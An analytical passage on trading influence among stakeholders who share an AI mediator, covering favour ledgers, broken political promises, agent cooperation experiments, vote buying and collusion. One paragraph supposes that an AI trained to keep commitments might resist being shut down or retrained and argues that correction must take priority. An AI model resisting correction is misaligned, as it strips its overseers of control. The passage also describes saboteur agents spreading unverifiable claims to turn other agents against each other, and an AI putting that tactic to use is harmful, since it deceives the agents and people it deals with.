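Turnover weakens these promises. In *Negotiating over Time* (Mannix, Tinsley and Bazerman, 1995), participants held ten similar negotiations with two issues in each. They could make a moderately good trade within a single negotiation, but the best trades required giving something up in one negotiation to gain more in another. Negotiators achieved less of this larger gain when they were more likely to move on. The researchers also expected people to resist a sacrifice more when it looked like a loss than when it looked like a smaller gain, but the results did not support this.

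An institution's promise can outlast the people who negotiated it, but only if their successors honor it. If A's director leaves in the spring, B needs to know whether the director made the promise personally or on A's behalf.

A long future can also make an agreement harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that governments have to choose among many possible agreements before they can enforce one. The longer they expect the agreement to last, the more they gain from holding out for better terms.

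Suppose an agreement would give B 4 a year starting now, but B could get 4.5 a year by holding out until next year. By waiting, B gives up this year's 4. At a discount factor of 0.9, the extra 0.5 a year is worth 4.5 today, so B should wait if it expects A to give in. At a discount factor of 0.5, the extra is worth only 0.5 today, so B should accept at once. Patience therefore makes B more likely to keep an agreement but also more likely to delay making one. Fearon suggests that this may explain the early arms competition of the Cold War better than the view that a long future encourages cooperation.

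A and B could bargain less hard over terms they will review in two years. But if either might leave at the review, it could be their last round, which makes promises due just before it less secure.

### Ledgers with limits and forgiveness

Taking turns works badly when chances to help arise irregularly. B may go three years without returning a favour, and A may not know whether B had no chance to return it or kept quiet about one. The economist Markus Möbius introduced a model of this situation in which each player privately learns of chances to do the other a favour.

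One solution is to keep a ledger of favours. *Efficient cooperation by exchanging favors* (Olszewski and Safronov, 2018) studies a version in which each player starts with a number of chips and in effect gives up one for each favour received. A player who runs out gets no more favours until it has done one, which caps how many favours anyone can take without doing any in return.

The cap wastes some opportunities. If each player starts with n chips and chances to help are equally likely to fall to either, then in the long run a fraction

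1 / (2n + 1)

of worthwhile favours go undone because the player who would benefit has no chips. That is one third if they start with one chip each and one eleventh if they start with five. Adding more chips reduces the waste, but a player who already has plenty may not bother to earn another that it won't spend for years.

Hauser and Hopenhayn (2008), in *Trading Favors*, found that players can do considerably better if they don't always exchange favours one for one. In the best arrangements, a favour is worth less in exchange as a player's entitlement to favours grows, and the position of the player who is behind gradually improves when nothing happens for a while. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships*, similarly found that letting a debt shrink during quiet periods can improve on a simple exchange of favours.

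Hauser and Hopenhayn also show that their arrangement is renegotiation-proof, meaning that the players never reach a point where both would rather abandon the rules and start again. The threat to end all trade after one breach is not renegotiation-proof, because after a breach both players would rather start again than stop trading.

An AI that keeps a group's ledger may see every decision that comes up. It could often tell whether B really had no chance to repay, so the group would need to forgive less. But the AI would still have to decide how many chips each favour was worth, because giving way on an annual budget is a bigger concession than giving way on the date of a meeting.

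### What politicians promised and delivered

Political deals can fail even when everyone who made a promise keeps it. In 2021, progressive Democrats in the US House of Representatives refused to pass an infrastructure bill unless a larger bill on social spending and climate passed too. Most of them dropped this demand on 5 November. In return, five moderate Democrats pledged in writing to vote for the social spending bill by the week of 15 November if official cost estimates matched the White House's figures. All five voted for it, and the House passed the bill on 19 November by 220 votes to 213.

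The bill also needed all 50 Democratic votes in the Senate. Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who had not signed the pledge, announced in December that he would oppose it. By then the infrastructure bill was law. A smaller bill, the Inflation Reduction Act, passed in August 2022 with about $370 billion for energy and climate, but without the paid leave and childcare programmes the progressives had wanted.

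In another trade, Manchin supported that act in return for a commitment from President Biden and the Democratic leaders of both chambers to advance legislation that autumn to speed up permits for energy projects. The Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, added the permitting proposal to a spending bill that Congress had to pass in September, but the proposal attracted too little support and Manchin asked him to take it out. In December the Senate split 47 to 47 on the proposal, which needed 60 votes. Manchin got part of what he wanted in June 2023, when a law raising the government's debt limit also approved a gas pipeline in his state and changed some permitting rules.

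The 2022 act had also extended extra health insurance subsidies until the end of 2025. Democrats demanded a further extension during that autumn's government shutdown. Eight senators from their side eventually voted to reopen the government after the Republican leader, John Thune, promised a Senate vote on the subsidies by mid-December. Thune did not promise that an extension would pass, and the Speaker of the House did not promise a vote. The Senate voted on 11 December, but the extension received only 51 of the 60 votes it needed, and the subsidies expired at the end of the month.

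Thune therefore kept his promise, but the senators who wanted the subsidies got nothing. A stakeholder in B's position should account for such failures when estimating p. If a promised vote has only a 50% chance of succeeding, B should refuse the swap even if A is completely honest.

Israel's 2020 rotation agreement comes closer to a broken promise. Benjamin Netanyahu was to be prime minister for 18 months and then hand over to Benny Gantz in November 2021. They even amended one of Israel's Basic Laws, which serve as its constitution, to create the post of alternate prime minister. If either side brought down the government, the other's leader would generally take over until the election, but not if the government fell because it had failed to pass a budget.

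The agreement called for a two-year budget, but Netanyahu insisted on one covering only 2020. No budget passed, and parliament dissolved automatically that December. Netanyahu remained in office and Gantz never became prime minister. Each blamed the other, but the exception had given Netanyahu, who already held the post, a way to avoid handing it over. The next government also had a rotation agreement, and when that government collapsed in 2022, Naftali Bennett did hand over to Yair Lapid, so keeping such a promise depends on the people who have to carry it out as well as on its legal wording.

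### What could an AI guarantee?

Instructing a shared AI to carry out both halves of the trade protects B if A later changes its mind, but the system's operator could still retrain the AI, replace it or edit its instructions. A could also leave and take its data or funding with it. If A runs the system, the AI gives B little more protection than A's promise alone.

Small risks add up. Suppose there is a 10% chance that A gets the instruction reversed, a 15% chance that the operator replaces the system without transferring its obligations and a 10% chance that A leaves. If these risks are independent and any of them would leave B with nothing, the chance of failure is

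1 − 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 31.15%,

which is just below B's limit of 31.25%. To reduce the risk, the group could keep the agreement in a record outside the model, require any new system to honour it and stop A or the operator from changing it alone.

Two tests from 2026 compare ways to make language-model agents cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran six models through four games in which each player does better by acting selfishly, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone is selfish. They told each model to maximise its own points and scored the results from 0% (everyone acted selfishly) to 100% (everyone cooperated).

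| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with records of their past behaviour | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that acts for players who choose to use it | 70% |
| A contract with payments that depend on what players do | 80% |

The models proposed and voted on the mediator's rules and the contract's terms. Tewolde and colleagues prove that rational players can sustain cooperation under every type of arrangement in the table if future rounds are likely enough, though they could also all act selfishly. The models did much better with some arrangements than with others, partly because weaker models often failed to use a mediator that would have helped them. In a simulated population where successful models became more common, the scores for repetition, mediation and contracts all rose to about 99% or 100%.

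In the repeated games, there was always an 80% chance of another round, so the last round was unpredictable. In a further test with the prisoner's dilemma, changing this chance to 70% or 90% made little difference, as theory would predict, because with those payoffs cooperation can last whenever the chance is at least 50%. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models would break promises as the end approached.

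Ng and Shen (2026) found a very different result for contracts in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. They simulated a market of 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3. Each agent produced one good and had to trade for two others, but it could take a partner's goods and deliver nothing. Over 200 rounds, they added more and more saboteurs that always cheated.

With a mediator, honest agents earned 1,556 points on average, compared with 1,209 if they could only talk and 1,130 if they could sign contracts. When both parties to a trade used the mediator, neither could cheat. Contracts only imposed a penalty of 6 points, twice the value of one unit of goods, and agents broke 708 of the 3,330 that fell due, or 21%. That fixed penalty may have been too small to protect larger trades. Agents also rejected many contracts or let them expire, and they made only about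 a fifth as many trades as when they could just talk.

Contracts probably did better in *CoopEval* partly because the software made the agreed payments automatically and players could set them high enough to make cheating unprofitable. Ng and Shen ran each version of their market only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

They also had saboteurs try to turn honest agents against one another. The most effective tactic was to mention a real trade and add a claim about motives that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Together with a flood of fake offers, this cut honest agents' earnings by 13%. The mediator could guarantee a trade once two agents had agreed to it, but they still had to trust each other enough to agree.

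Both studies support guaranteeing execution rather than relying on goodwill, but they leave out the main risks in A and B's case. The simulation ran the mediator, so no operator could retrain it or change its instructions halfway through. The market agents exchanged goods within a single round, while B has to wait a year.

### When should a promise give way?

Some promises should be cancelled when the facts change. Suppose A has promised B control of next year's decision, which turns out to be worth 20 to A and is still worth 8 to B, on a common scale. If the AI carries out the swap anyway, the group loses 12. But if A could cancel the promise just by saying how much the decision is worth to it, A might exaggerate.

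A could instead ask B to release it from the promise in exchange for something B values at more than 8, such as the next two decisions. This doesn't require measuring A's and B's interests on a common scale, and it tests whether A is sincere, since A will make the offer only if the decision matters enough to it. B might hold out for most of A's gain, so when they first make the trade, they could agree on what A would give B to cancel it. Any other exceptions should depend on events that neither side controls, unlike the budget exception in Israel's rotation agreement.

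Reopening a deal can also damage the relationship that made it possible. Hemsley (2024), in *Opening the Negotiation System*, studied partners who had to renegotiate after problems carrying out their agreement. Negotiators usually get better joint results by looking for gains on both sides than by competing over shares, but the cooperative approach could do worse when they had to renegotiate. A and B should therefore decide in advance how they will handle a failure, even if they are on good terms now.

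A promise between stakeholders also should not stop people from correcting the AI. If the system is making dangerous mistakes, the people responsible for it must be able to shut it down or retrain it, even if B has not yet received the promised influence. An AI trained to keep its commitments in all circumstances might treat that correction as a breach and resist it. The instruction to favour B next year should therefore apply only while the people responsible allow the system to run.

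This lets A raise a false alarm just before B's turn. The group can remove most of the temptation by separating the power to stop the AI from the power to make the decision. If a shutdown sends next year's decision to a coin toss, A can expect to gain only 1 from a false alarm, and B can still expect 4. The group could also postpone the decision until someone with no stake in it has investigated. Making A compensate B after every shutdown would deter false alarms more strongly, but it would also discourage A from reporting a real fault.

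## Who can be exploited, and should some influence be barred from trade?

The harder a promise is to break, the more it matters that both sides made a reasonable bargain. A stakeholder in urgent need may trade away future influence for too little, or lose out because the other side has a better negotiator. A broker can also arrange a deal to benefit itself. Even if everyone agreed to the terms, an AI that carries them out faithfully would make the harm harder to undo.

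### Selling the future in a bad year

Suppose A and B face one decision a year and normally settle it by coin toss. Controlling a decision is worth 10 to either of them. Both usually have a discount factor of 0.9. This year B is in a funding crisis and can hardly think beyond it, so its discount factor falls to 0.3. A offers B this year's decision in exchange for control of later ones.

A certain win this year is worth 5 more to B than a coin toss. B loses an expected 5 on each later decision it gives up, at the time that decision is made. The table shows each side's overall gain compared with tossing coins.

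| Later decisions B gives up | A's gain | B's gain, judged in the crisis (0.3) | B's gain, judged as usual (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3.55 | 3.05 | −3.55 |
| 3 | 7.20 | 2.92 | −7.20 |
| All of them, for ever | 40.00 | 2.86 | −40.00 |

During the crisis, B sees giving up every later decision as hardly worse than giving up two, so A has good reason to ask for all of them. By its usual standards, B would be trading something worth 45 for something worth 5.

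It matters why B's discount factor fell. If B will close unless it wins this year, later decisions are worth little to it, and the trade may save it. If B is only short of cash until the spring, it will regret the trade for years. A mediator that relies only on B's stated preferences can't distinguish these cases, but it could ask B where it expects to be in two years and show it the last column of the table. A stakeholder can also lose influence without selling any, if the weights an AI gives to stakeholders drift towards more patient parties.

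Philosophers have the same worry about selling votes for money. *Impartiality and democracy* (Jeffers, 2022) summarises the argument that poor people would sell because they need the money, and rich people would buy. Elections would then produce laws that favour the rich, including economic rules that could leave the poor worse off. B could face a similar spiral if it sold its influence over next year's budget.

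### Bargaining through a weaker agent

Even when neither side is desperate, a skilled negotiator can win nearly all the gains from a trade.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured what a better agent is worth in a small market. In December 2025, the AI company gave 69 employees $100 each, and its model Claude asked them what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then advertised the goods, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

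The researchers ran four versions of the market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People exchanged real goods based on only one of the Opus-only markets, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more on average than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The mean price was about $20, so having the stronger agent was worth roughly an eighth of the price. With the same buyer and seller, a broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic cautions that the average differences may be overestimates if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

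Participants did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. These averages could conceal deals that were unfair in opposite directions, but participants' rankings also showed no clear preference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once the researchers controlled for what sellers had asked for, so people could not make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions.

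The agents traded snowboards and ping-pong balls, not votes, and the participants were colleagues who had volunteered. Influence may be harder to price, because someone selling a bike can look up what similar bikes cost, but nobody publishes prices for a say in next year's budget. But stakeholders who trade for years can compare their results and may eventually notice that one of them always does better.

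### Three bills that nobody wanted

A broker can do more damage than a tough negotiator, because it chooses what everybody votes on. *Slicing and Bundling* (Câmara and Eguia, 2017) gives an example with three voters and an agenda setter who wants to pass policies on education, gun control and taxes. Each voter gains 3 from one policy and loses 2 from each of the others. The agenda setter can divide the policies into parts and combine the parts into bills.

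| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education alone | 3 | −2 | −2 | Fails |
| Gun control alone | −2 | 3 | −2 | Fails |
| Taxes alone | −2 | −2 | 3 | Fails |
| All three in one bill | −1 | −1 | −1 | Fails |
| Half of education, half of gun control | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | Passes |
| Half of education, half of taxes | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | Passes |
| Half of gun control, half of taxes | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Passes |

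The last three bills together enact all three policies in full, so every voter ends up with −1, although all of them would have rejected the same package as a single bill. No voter can avoid a loss by acting alone. If voter 1 opposed the first half-and-half bill, it would fail, but the other two would still pass and voter 1 would have −1.5.

Câmara and Eguia prove a more general result for majority voting. If a majority would reject the agenda setter's whole programme but some bill could pass, the agenda that is best for the setter never leaves a majority better off than if nothing had passed. If it did, the setter could add more of its own policies until the benefit was gone.

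The setter in this model has to know how strongly everyone feels, which is what stakeholders tell an AI mediator. The mediator's operator could also use a simpler trick that Casella and Macé describe, adding an unpopular item to a popular package. The swap leaves A 3.5 and B 2.5 better off than coin tosses would, so both would still accept it with an added clause that made each of them 2 worse off and benefited only the operator.

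Câmara and Eguia prove that two remedies, requiring unanimity and allowing only one bill, each protect voters who all rank the policies in the same order. The voters in the table rank them differently, but unanimity would still protect them because no combination of these policies benefits all three. With a limit of one bill, however, the setter could propose all of education, all of gun control and half of taxes. Voters 1 and 2 would break even and let it pass, and voter 3 would lose 2.5, which is more than under the three separate bills.

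A ban on combining issues would also work here, since each policy fails on its own. US securities rules take this approach for shareholder votes, and in 2013 a federal judge stopped Apple from bundling several charter changes into a single shareholder proposal. But the ban would also prevent A and B from combining their two decisions. A mediator could instead show stakeholders a running total of everything they have approved, and ask them to confirm the whole set before any of it takes effect. In the example, all three would refuse.

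### Middlemen who hold votes

Some brokers buy votes from one party and sell them to another. Iaryczower and Oliveros (2015), in *Power Brokers*, mention Néstor Kirchner, a provincial governor who later became president of Argentina. In 1991 he brokered a deal that won the oil-producing provinces' support for privatising the national oil company.

Their model has three parties that meet two at a time and can buy each other's votes. In the case they examine most closely, one party has a majority and would never sell directly to the final buyer, but it will sell to a middleman, who passes the votes on. Unlike an ordinary trader, who profits by selling for more than it paid, the middleman must prefer the final buyer's policy both to the existing policy and to the one the majority party wanted. The original seller can therefore charge the middleman part of the cost of a change they both expect.

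The seller also has to trust the middleman not to keep the votes and enact its own favourite policy. The middleman in the model has no special power to commit itself, so only its own interests prevent this. An AI broker with no interest in the outcome could not serve as this kind of middleman, but it might not need to, because if it can carry out both halves of a trade at once, it never has to hold anyone's votes.

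These deals always leave the three parties better off in total than if the majority party had enacted its own policy. But the gain can be close to zero, and much better policies may exist. In one example, the brokered policy is worth 525 in total, while the middleman's own favourite would have been worth 1,010. The final buyer may also end up worse off than without a middleman. Stakeholders should therefore ask any broker what outcome it wants, and be especially wary of one that takes control of their votes, even briefly.

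### Should votes be for sale at all?

Christopher Freiman, a philosopher whose views Jeffers reviews, defends vote selling, arguing that it benefits both buyer and seller. Freiman also thinks that people should be free to use their votes as they like unless there is a strong reason to stop them. *Voting Squared* (2015), whose authors had founded a company to sell quadratic voting, traces the problem of intense preferences back to ancient democracies.

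Other defenders attach conditions. Jason Brennan would allow people to sell their votes only if they still vote for something they have good reason to think will serve the common good. James Stacey Taylor would limit spending, require competition between buyers and adjust prices to the seller's wealth.

Opponents reply that some rights are not property. Parents may not sell their rights over their children, and jurors may not sell their votes on a defendant's guilt, because they hold these rights in order to raise children and do justice. The legal scholar Margaret Radin calls such rights market-inalienable. Michael Walzer describes voting as part of collective self-government, a purpose that selling a vote for cash does not serve. A market can also undermine the secret ballot, since people reveal what they want when they accept or refuse offers.

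Jeffers argues that storable votes and quadratic voting with equal budgets avoid these objections, because nobody can turn a vote into cash and everyone keeps taking part. The swap between A and B seems acceptable for much the same reasons. But it doesn't seem acceptable for B to sell its say in every later decision, because B would then have no say at all. Influence is also harder to separate from money when the decisions are about money. If A lets B win a vote on who gets this year's surplus, A is in effect paying B in cash.

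A vote sale that suits both buyer and seller may still wrong someone else. *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism* (Lippert-Rasmussen, 2022) describes three people on a long camping trip who can make either fishing rods or bows and arrows. Two prefer rods, but the third pays one of them to vote for bows. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks the remaining camper has no duty to accept the result on account of the vote. The campers disagreed about what the group should do, and the seller's vote reflected the payment rather than his view on that question. Lippert-Rasmussen admits that he has little to say to anyone who does not share this intuition.

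Suppose the buyer had instead offered to let the seller choose next month's campsite. If the seller prefers bows and his own choice of campsite to rods and the buyer's choice, his vote does express a view about what the group should do on the two decisions together. The objection is therefore weaker against logrolling than against selling votes. Upright can still complain that the other two have settled both questions without him.

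Jeffers has a different objection, which also applies to storable votes. He imagines a ballot with ten proposals, one of them a tax on e-cigarettes, and ten credits for each voter. Smokers, sellers and cancer doctors would spend many of their credits on the tax. Most other people would save theirs for matters that affected them more, although they might weigh the arguments about it more evenly. Had they voted on the tax, their votes would have reflected small, widespread effects, such as the nuisance of second-hand vapour. Campaigners would no longer need to write moderate proposals to win these people over.

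Jeffers offers no data on the size of this loss, but the argument helps identify votes that a group should not trade. If A and B disagree about whether A broke a promise, a stakeholder unaffected by the result is the best judge, and for that reason would also be the first to sell its vote. The same applies to judging whether the AI is working safely.

### What the law allows

US law treats swapping votes differently from selling them. Before the 2000 presidential election, two websites paired supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested states with supporters of Al Gore in states where the result was not in doubt, and the two people in each pair promised to vote for each other's candidate. This could help Gore win the contested states without reducing Nader's national share, which had to exceed 5% for his party to receive federal funds. One site had matched 5,041 people when California's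 chief election official threatened its owners with prosecution, and both sites stopped arranging swaps.

In *Porter v. Bowen*, Judge Fisher (2007) ruled for a federal appeals court that the threat had violated the right to free speech. Buying a vote expresses only a willingness to trade votes for private profit, whereas voters who swap can gain only a better chance of the election result they want. The court protected swaps made "honestly and without money changing hands" and the websites that arranged them.

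The court accepted that people could cheat by lying about where they lived, swapping the same vote several times or breaking their word. But Fisher noted that California had no evidence of fraud on these sites and had not shown that it needed to shut down the matching completely. Nobody could find out how many people kept their promises, because the ballot was secret.

Under company law, a vote sale can be barred because it might hurt other shareholders. A shareholder who sells a share passes on its vote. Selling the vote alone is more suspect, because the buyer can influence the company without losing money if its value falls. New York generally forbids such sales, while Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, is more flexible. In the 1982 case *Schreiber v. Carney*, a shareholder with the power to block a merger had dropped its opposition in return for a loan from the company.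 The court held that buying a vote was not automatically illegal, but that the deal had to be fair and could not defraud or disenfranchise other shareholders. Independent shareholders had approved the loan after learning the details, which counted in the deal's favor.

An AI mediator could adopt both tests by refusing to arrange payments for votes and asking other stakeholders to approve any swap that affects them. These laws cover elections and companies, so a group that shares an AI may have to write such rules into its own agreement.

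### Binding people who did not agree

Asking outsiders for approval works only if they can answer. In the earlier example, stakeholder C was absent when A and B agreed to their swap, which caused C an expected loss of 7. A and B together gained only 6, so they could not have compensated C and still come out ahead. If C had lost only 2, they could have compensated C with computing time and kept most of their gain. Requiring compensation for absent stakeholders therefore stops the harmful swap and allows the useful one, as long as the group can measure the losses. Requiring C's consent avoids measuring them, but C could then hold out for nearly all of the gain.

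Future stakeholders cannot consent to a trade or hold out for better terms. In 1789, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that no generation had the right to bind the next. He calculated from tables of life expectancy that laws and public debts should lapse after 19 years. Madison replied that some debts, such as those a country takes on to repel an invasion, mainly benefit later generations, and that it is fair for those generations to help pay.

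Madison's point suggests asking whether an institution's later leaders will share in the benefit of a trade that uses up their influence. Later directors of B would benefit if the current director gave up five years of influence to win a vote on a data centre that B will use for ten, but they would lose influence for nothing if the director gave it up for a conference this summer. This test is imperfect because a director can describe almost anything as a long-term investment. The group could also appoint someone to argue for B's future leaders before B trades away influence beyond the current director's term. An AI could help with that argument, but it would have to guess what those leaders will want.

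A stakeholder can also change its mind. After the crisis, B is still the institution that made the trade, so it has a weaker complaint than a successor or an outsider. If B could cancel whenever its priorities changed, nobody would trade with it, and it could not have gotten help in the crisis. Limiting what B can sell in the first place is easier to justify than releasing it from the trade afterwards.

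### What limits would cost

A cap on borrowing limits how much future influence a stakeholder can give up. If B could sell at most two later decisions, its loss, judged by its usual standards, would fall from 40 to 3.55. A cap of one would stop the trade, because A would lose 0.5 by trading.

The cap of two can also block a trade that B would never regret. Suppose B is as patient as usual, but this year's decision is worth 30 to B and 20 to A. If B is certain to win it instead of tossing a coin, B gains 15 and A loses 10. Two later decisions are worth 8.55 to A, so A refuses. Three are worth about 12.2, so a trade for three would leave A better off by 2.2 and B by 2.8, but the cap forbids it. If this year's decision were worth only 10 to A, the cap would help B, because A would accept two later decisions when it might otherwise have held out for three.

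An expiry date returns influence to the seller after a fixed time. In Delaware, for example, permission for someone else to cast a shareholder's vote lapses after three years unless the document sets a different period. Such a limit protects successors, but it rules out trades that take longer to complete. With a discount factor of 0.9, A and B's original swap would still leave A better off by about 3.9 and B by about 0.9 if the second decision came up after five years, but a three-year limit would prevent the swap. A stakeholder that owed a favour could also delay the decision until its promise expired, so any delay that stakeholder causes should not count towards the limit.

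A cooling-off period lets either side cancel soon after agreeing. Thirty days would help a director who had panicked before a board meeting, but not an institution whose crisis lasts all year. It also doesn't help if the first decision can't wait, because B can't reverse a decision that the group has already carried out. B could also use the time to look for a better offer, so A would probably demand better terms to make up for that risk.

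Equal representation means giving every stakeholder an equally capable AI agent. This would address the gap Anthropic found between its models, but it would not help B in a crisis, because a better agent cannot make B's need less urgent. The cheapest way to make agents equal is to give everyone a weak one, but that could mean fewer trades. In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Giving everyone a strong agent instead may require richer stakeholders to subsidise poorer ones.

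Some rights could be excluded from trade. The strongest candidates are votes on the trading rules, on who controls the AI and on whether someone has broken a promise, along with the right to see the record of past trades. A stakeholder that sold these could do little to defend its remaining influence.

Such a ban also prevents some beneficial trades. Suppose choosing the AI's auditor is worth 9 to A and 1 to B. Compared with a coin toss, B would lose 0.5 by giving up its say and A would gain 4.5, so if both values are on a common scale, the ban forgoes a net gain of 4. The group should therefore keep the list of protected rights short. It should also ask why the auditor matters so much to A, since A may want one who will overlook its broken promises.

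## How could participants or their AI agents collude?

Protecting certain votes from trade does little good if stakeholders can evade the rules together. Collusion here means coordination that defeats a rule's purpose at other people's expense. It is hard to recognise because permitted trades also involve coordination and can harm outsiders, so whether a trade counts as collusion depends on what the rule is for. For example, a vote swap can make a majority vote reflect how strongly people feel, which it otherwise ignores, but the same kind of swap can distort quadratic voting, which already measures this.

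In the online discussion *quadratic voting and collusion*, one reader asked whether "collusion" was just political organising, such as the Teamsters union's alliance with the civil rights movement. The original poster replied that it meant spreading votes across several people to avoid the rising cost of each extra vote. By that definition, a union member who votes for civil rights because they have come to care about them is not colluding, but one who does it only in return for help on wages is, even though their ballots look identical.

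### Sharing the cost of votes

Suppose two allies care about different issues, and each plans to spend 4 units of a quadratic voting budget on its own issue, giving each issue 2 votes. If each ally instead spends 1 unit on each issue, both issues still get 2 votes, and each ally saves 2 units. If they also spend the savings, putting 2 units each on each issue, each ally casts about 1.41 votes per issue, so each issue gets about 2.83. An opponent who spends 4 units on one of these issues would have tied with a single ally but now loses, and would need 8 units to tie.

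With n allies and n separate issues, pooling multiplies the votes on each issue by √n, so nine allies would get three times as many. Pooling works because each extra vote on an issue costs more than the last. The table compares three rules for two allies who care nothing about each other's issue.

| Rule | Votes on each issue without pooling | Votes on each issue with pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Storable votes, four per person | 4 | 4 |
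| Quadratic voting, four units per person | 2 | 2.83 |
| One vote per person on each issue | 1 | 2 |

The blog post *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* argued that quadratic voting rewards organised blocs more than ordinary voting, because a bloc also has a reason to buy more votes. A reader replied that ordinary voting is the extreme case, since nobody can buy a second vote at any price. The table supports this reply where budgets are fixed. The post's worry is more serious where people pay money for votes, because bloc members with a common aim benefit from one another's purchases and will buy more together than separately.

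*The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) compares the version of quadratic voting that uses money with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, an older rule that charges voters for the harm they cause others by changing the result. Two people can defeat the older rule if both wildly exaggerate how much they want the same outcome, because neither then changes the result alone and so neither pays.

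Weyl estimated that under quadratic voting, three to seven of the most extreme voters could do real damage in an electorate the size of California's if they kept their pact and nobody suspected them. But members of a pact may be tempted to let the others pay for the votes, and a pact that nobody wanted to break would need nearly 100 people. If the public expected collusion, other voters would buy more votes in response, and it would take roughly a thousand colluders to make much difference.

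Weyl did not prove these results rigorously. They are also not very reassuring for small groups, since two allies among five stakeholders already make up 40% of the voters.

### Stored votes and false identities

Allies can lend storable votes to one another, although pooling votes does not create more of them. In Casella's original version, members get one vote per meeting and cannot borrow from the future. If B votes A's way today and A votes B's way at the next meeting, A has in effect borrowed a vote. A third member, C, with only one vote to cast today, loses to their two. Giving everyone all their votes at the start removes the need for such loans.

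Allies who want the same results can also plan where to spend their votes. Suppose three allies and one opponent have four votes each for three decisions. The allies can guarantee winning two decisions by putting five votes on each, because the opponent has only four. That leaves the allies two votes for the third decision, which the opponent can win with three. The allies therefore choose which decision the opponent wins, and it may be the one that matters least to the opponent. But a permanent minority needs the same kind of planning to win anything, so banning such planning would hurt the people the voting rule can protect.

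A stakeholder can gain extra influence without allies by posing as several people. Under quadratic voting, someone with 4 units can cast 2 votes on an issue, but could cast 4 by dividing the units among four names. If each name came with its own 4 units, the total would be 8 votes. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025), a paper on measuring concentration of power, warns that false identities and large blocs both get around the rule that each extra vote takes more units, so quadratic voting may concentrate influence. Weyl estimated that one extreme voter posing as one or two dozen people could make a significant difference in California if nobody expected it.

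With institutions, it is hard to decide what counts as one stakeholder. A ministry and an agency it controls may be legally separate but follow the same instructions. Giving each AI agent a budget would make the problem worse, because a stakeholder can create as many agents as it likes. Budgets should therefore belong to stakeholders, however many agents represent them.

### Where voting power is openly for sale

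Much of the evidence on markets for influence comes from online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens, usually one vote per token. *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2024) reports that there are more than 10,000 of them. Turnout averages about 6.3%, and the top tenth of voters hold 76.2% of the voting power used. Many other token holders never use their votes and might be glad to rent them out.

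Curve, an exchange for digital currencies, holds a weekly vote on how to divide newly issued tokens among its trading pools. Members get votes by locking up their tokens, and a four-year lock brings the most. This is meant to give influence to people with a stake in Curve's future. But another organisation, Convex, holds 45% of the locked tokens, and its own members vote every two weeks on how to use them. A service called Votium pays those members to vote for particular pools.

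Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan (2023), in *Emergent Outcomes of the veToken Model*, traced $248 million in such payments between September 2021 and March 2023. After the first eight votes, the correlation between a pool's share of the payments and its share of the votes was 0.99. They caution that the correlation does not prove the payments caused the votes, because some members may have had their own reasons to support the same pools.

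The largest buyer, the currency issuer Frax, paid more than $100 million. It paid about 1.5 cents per vote through Votium, compared with 5.1 cents when it locked Curve tokens itself, although it could eventually recover the locked tokens. Frax could therefore gain influence over Curve without the long commitment that the rule was supposed to require.

LobbyFi rents out votes on general decisions. Token holders lend it their voting power, and it sells the use of the whole block in a single vote, at a fixed price or by auction. In April 2025, CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO* reported that a buyer had paid about $10,000 to use 19.3 million votes in Arbitrum DAO. The tokens that carried those votes were worth over $6.5 million, so the rent was about 0.15% of their value. The buyer used the votes to support a candidate for Arbitrum's oversight and transparency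 committee, the kind of election in which a group has most reason to prevent vote buying.

An industry report by Colebrander and Nave, *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*, estimates that an attacker would need about 200 million votes to be reasonably sure of forcing a harmful proposal through Arbitrum, roughly ten times what the vote broker LobbyFi controls. LobbyFi's staff choose which proposals to list and set the prices. That may prevent some abuses, but it lets the broker decide whose influence is for sale.

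Paying for votes can also help people who have been wronged. Colebrander and Nave describe an organisation, Tribe, that voted to compensate the victims of an $80 million theft and then reversed its decision. Two other organisations, which had lost about $21 million between them, offered Tribe's members over $9 million to support repayment, and in September 2022 the members voted to repay everyone. The buyers had money at stake, but they were also holding Tribe to its original promise.

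Researchers cannot easily identify vote sales, so studies of the wider effects mostly measure concentrated voting power or token trading. Han, Lee and Li (2026), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, studied 570 token-governed organisations. A one-standard-deviation rise in vote concentration was associated with 3.9 percentage points lower weekly growth in deposited assets. Deposited assets grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week in organisations that rewarded members for locking up tokens. Locks may therefore help even if some members sell the votes that come with them, but the faster growth may also arise because well-run organisations are more likely to adopt locks.

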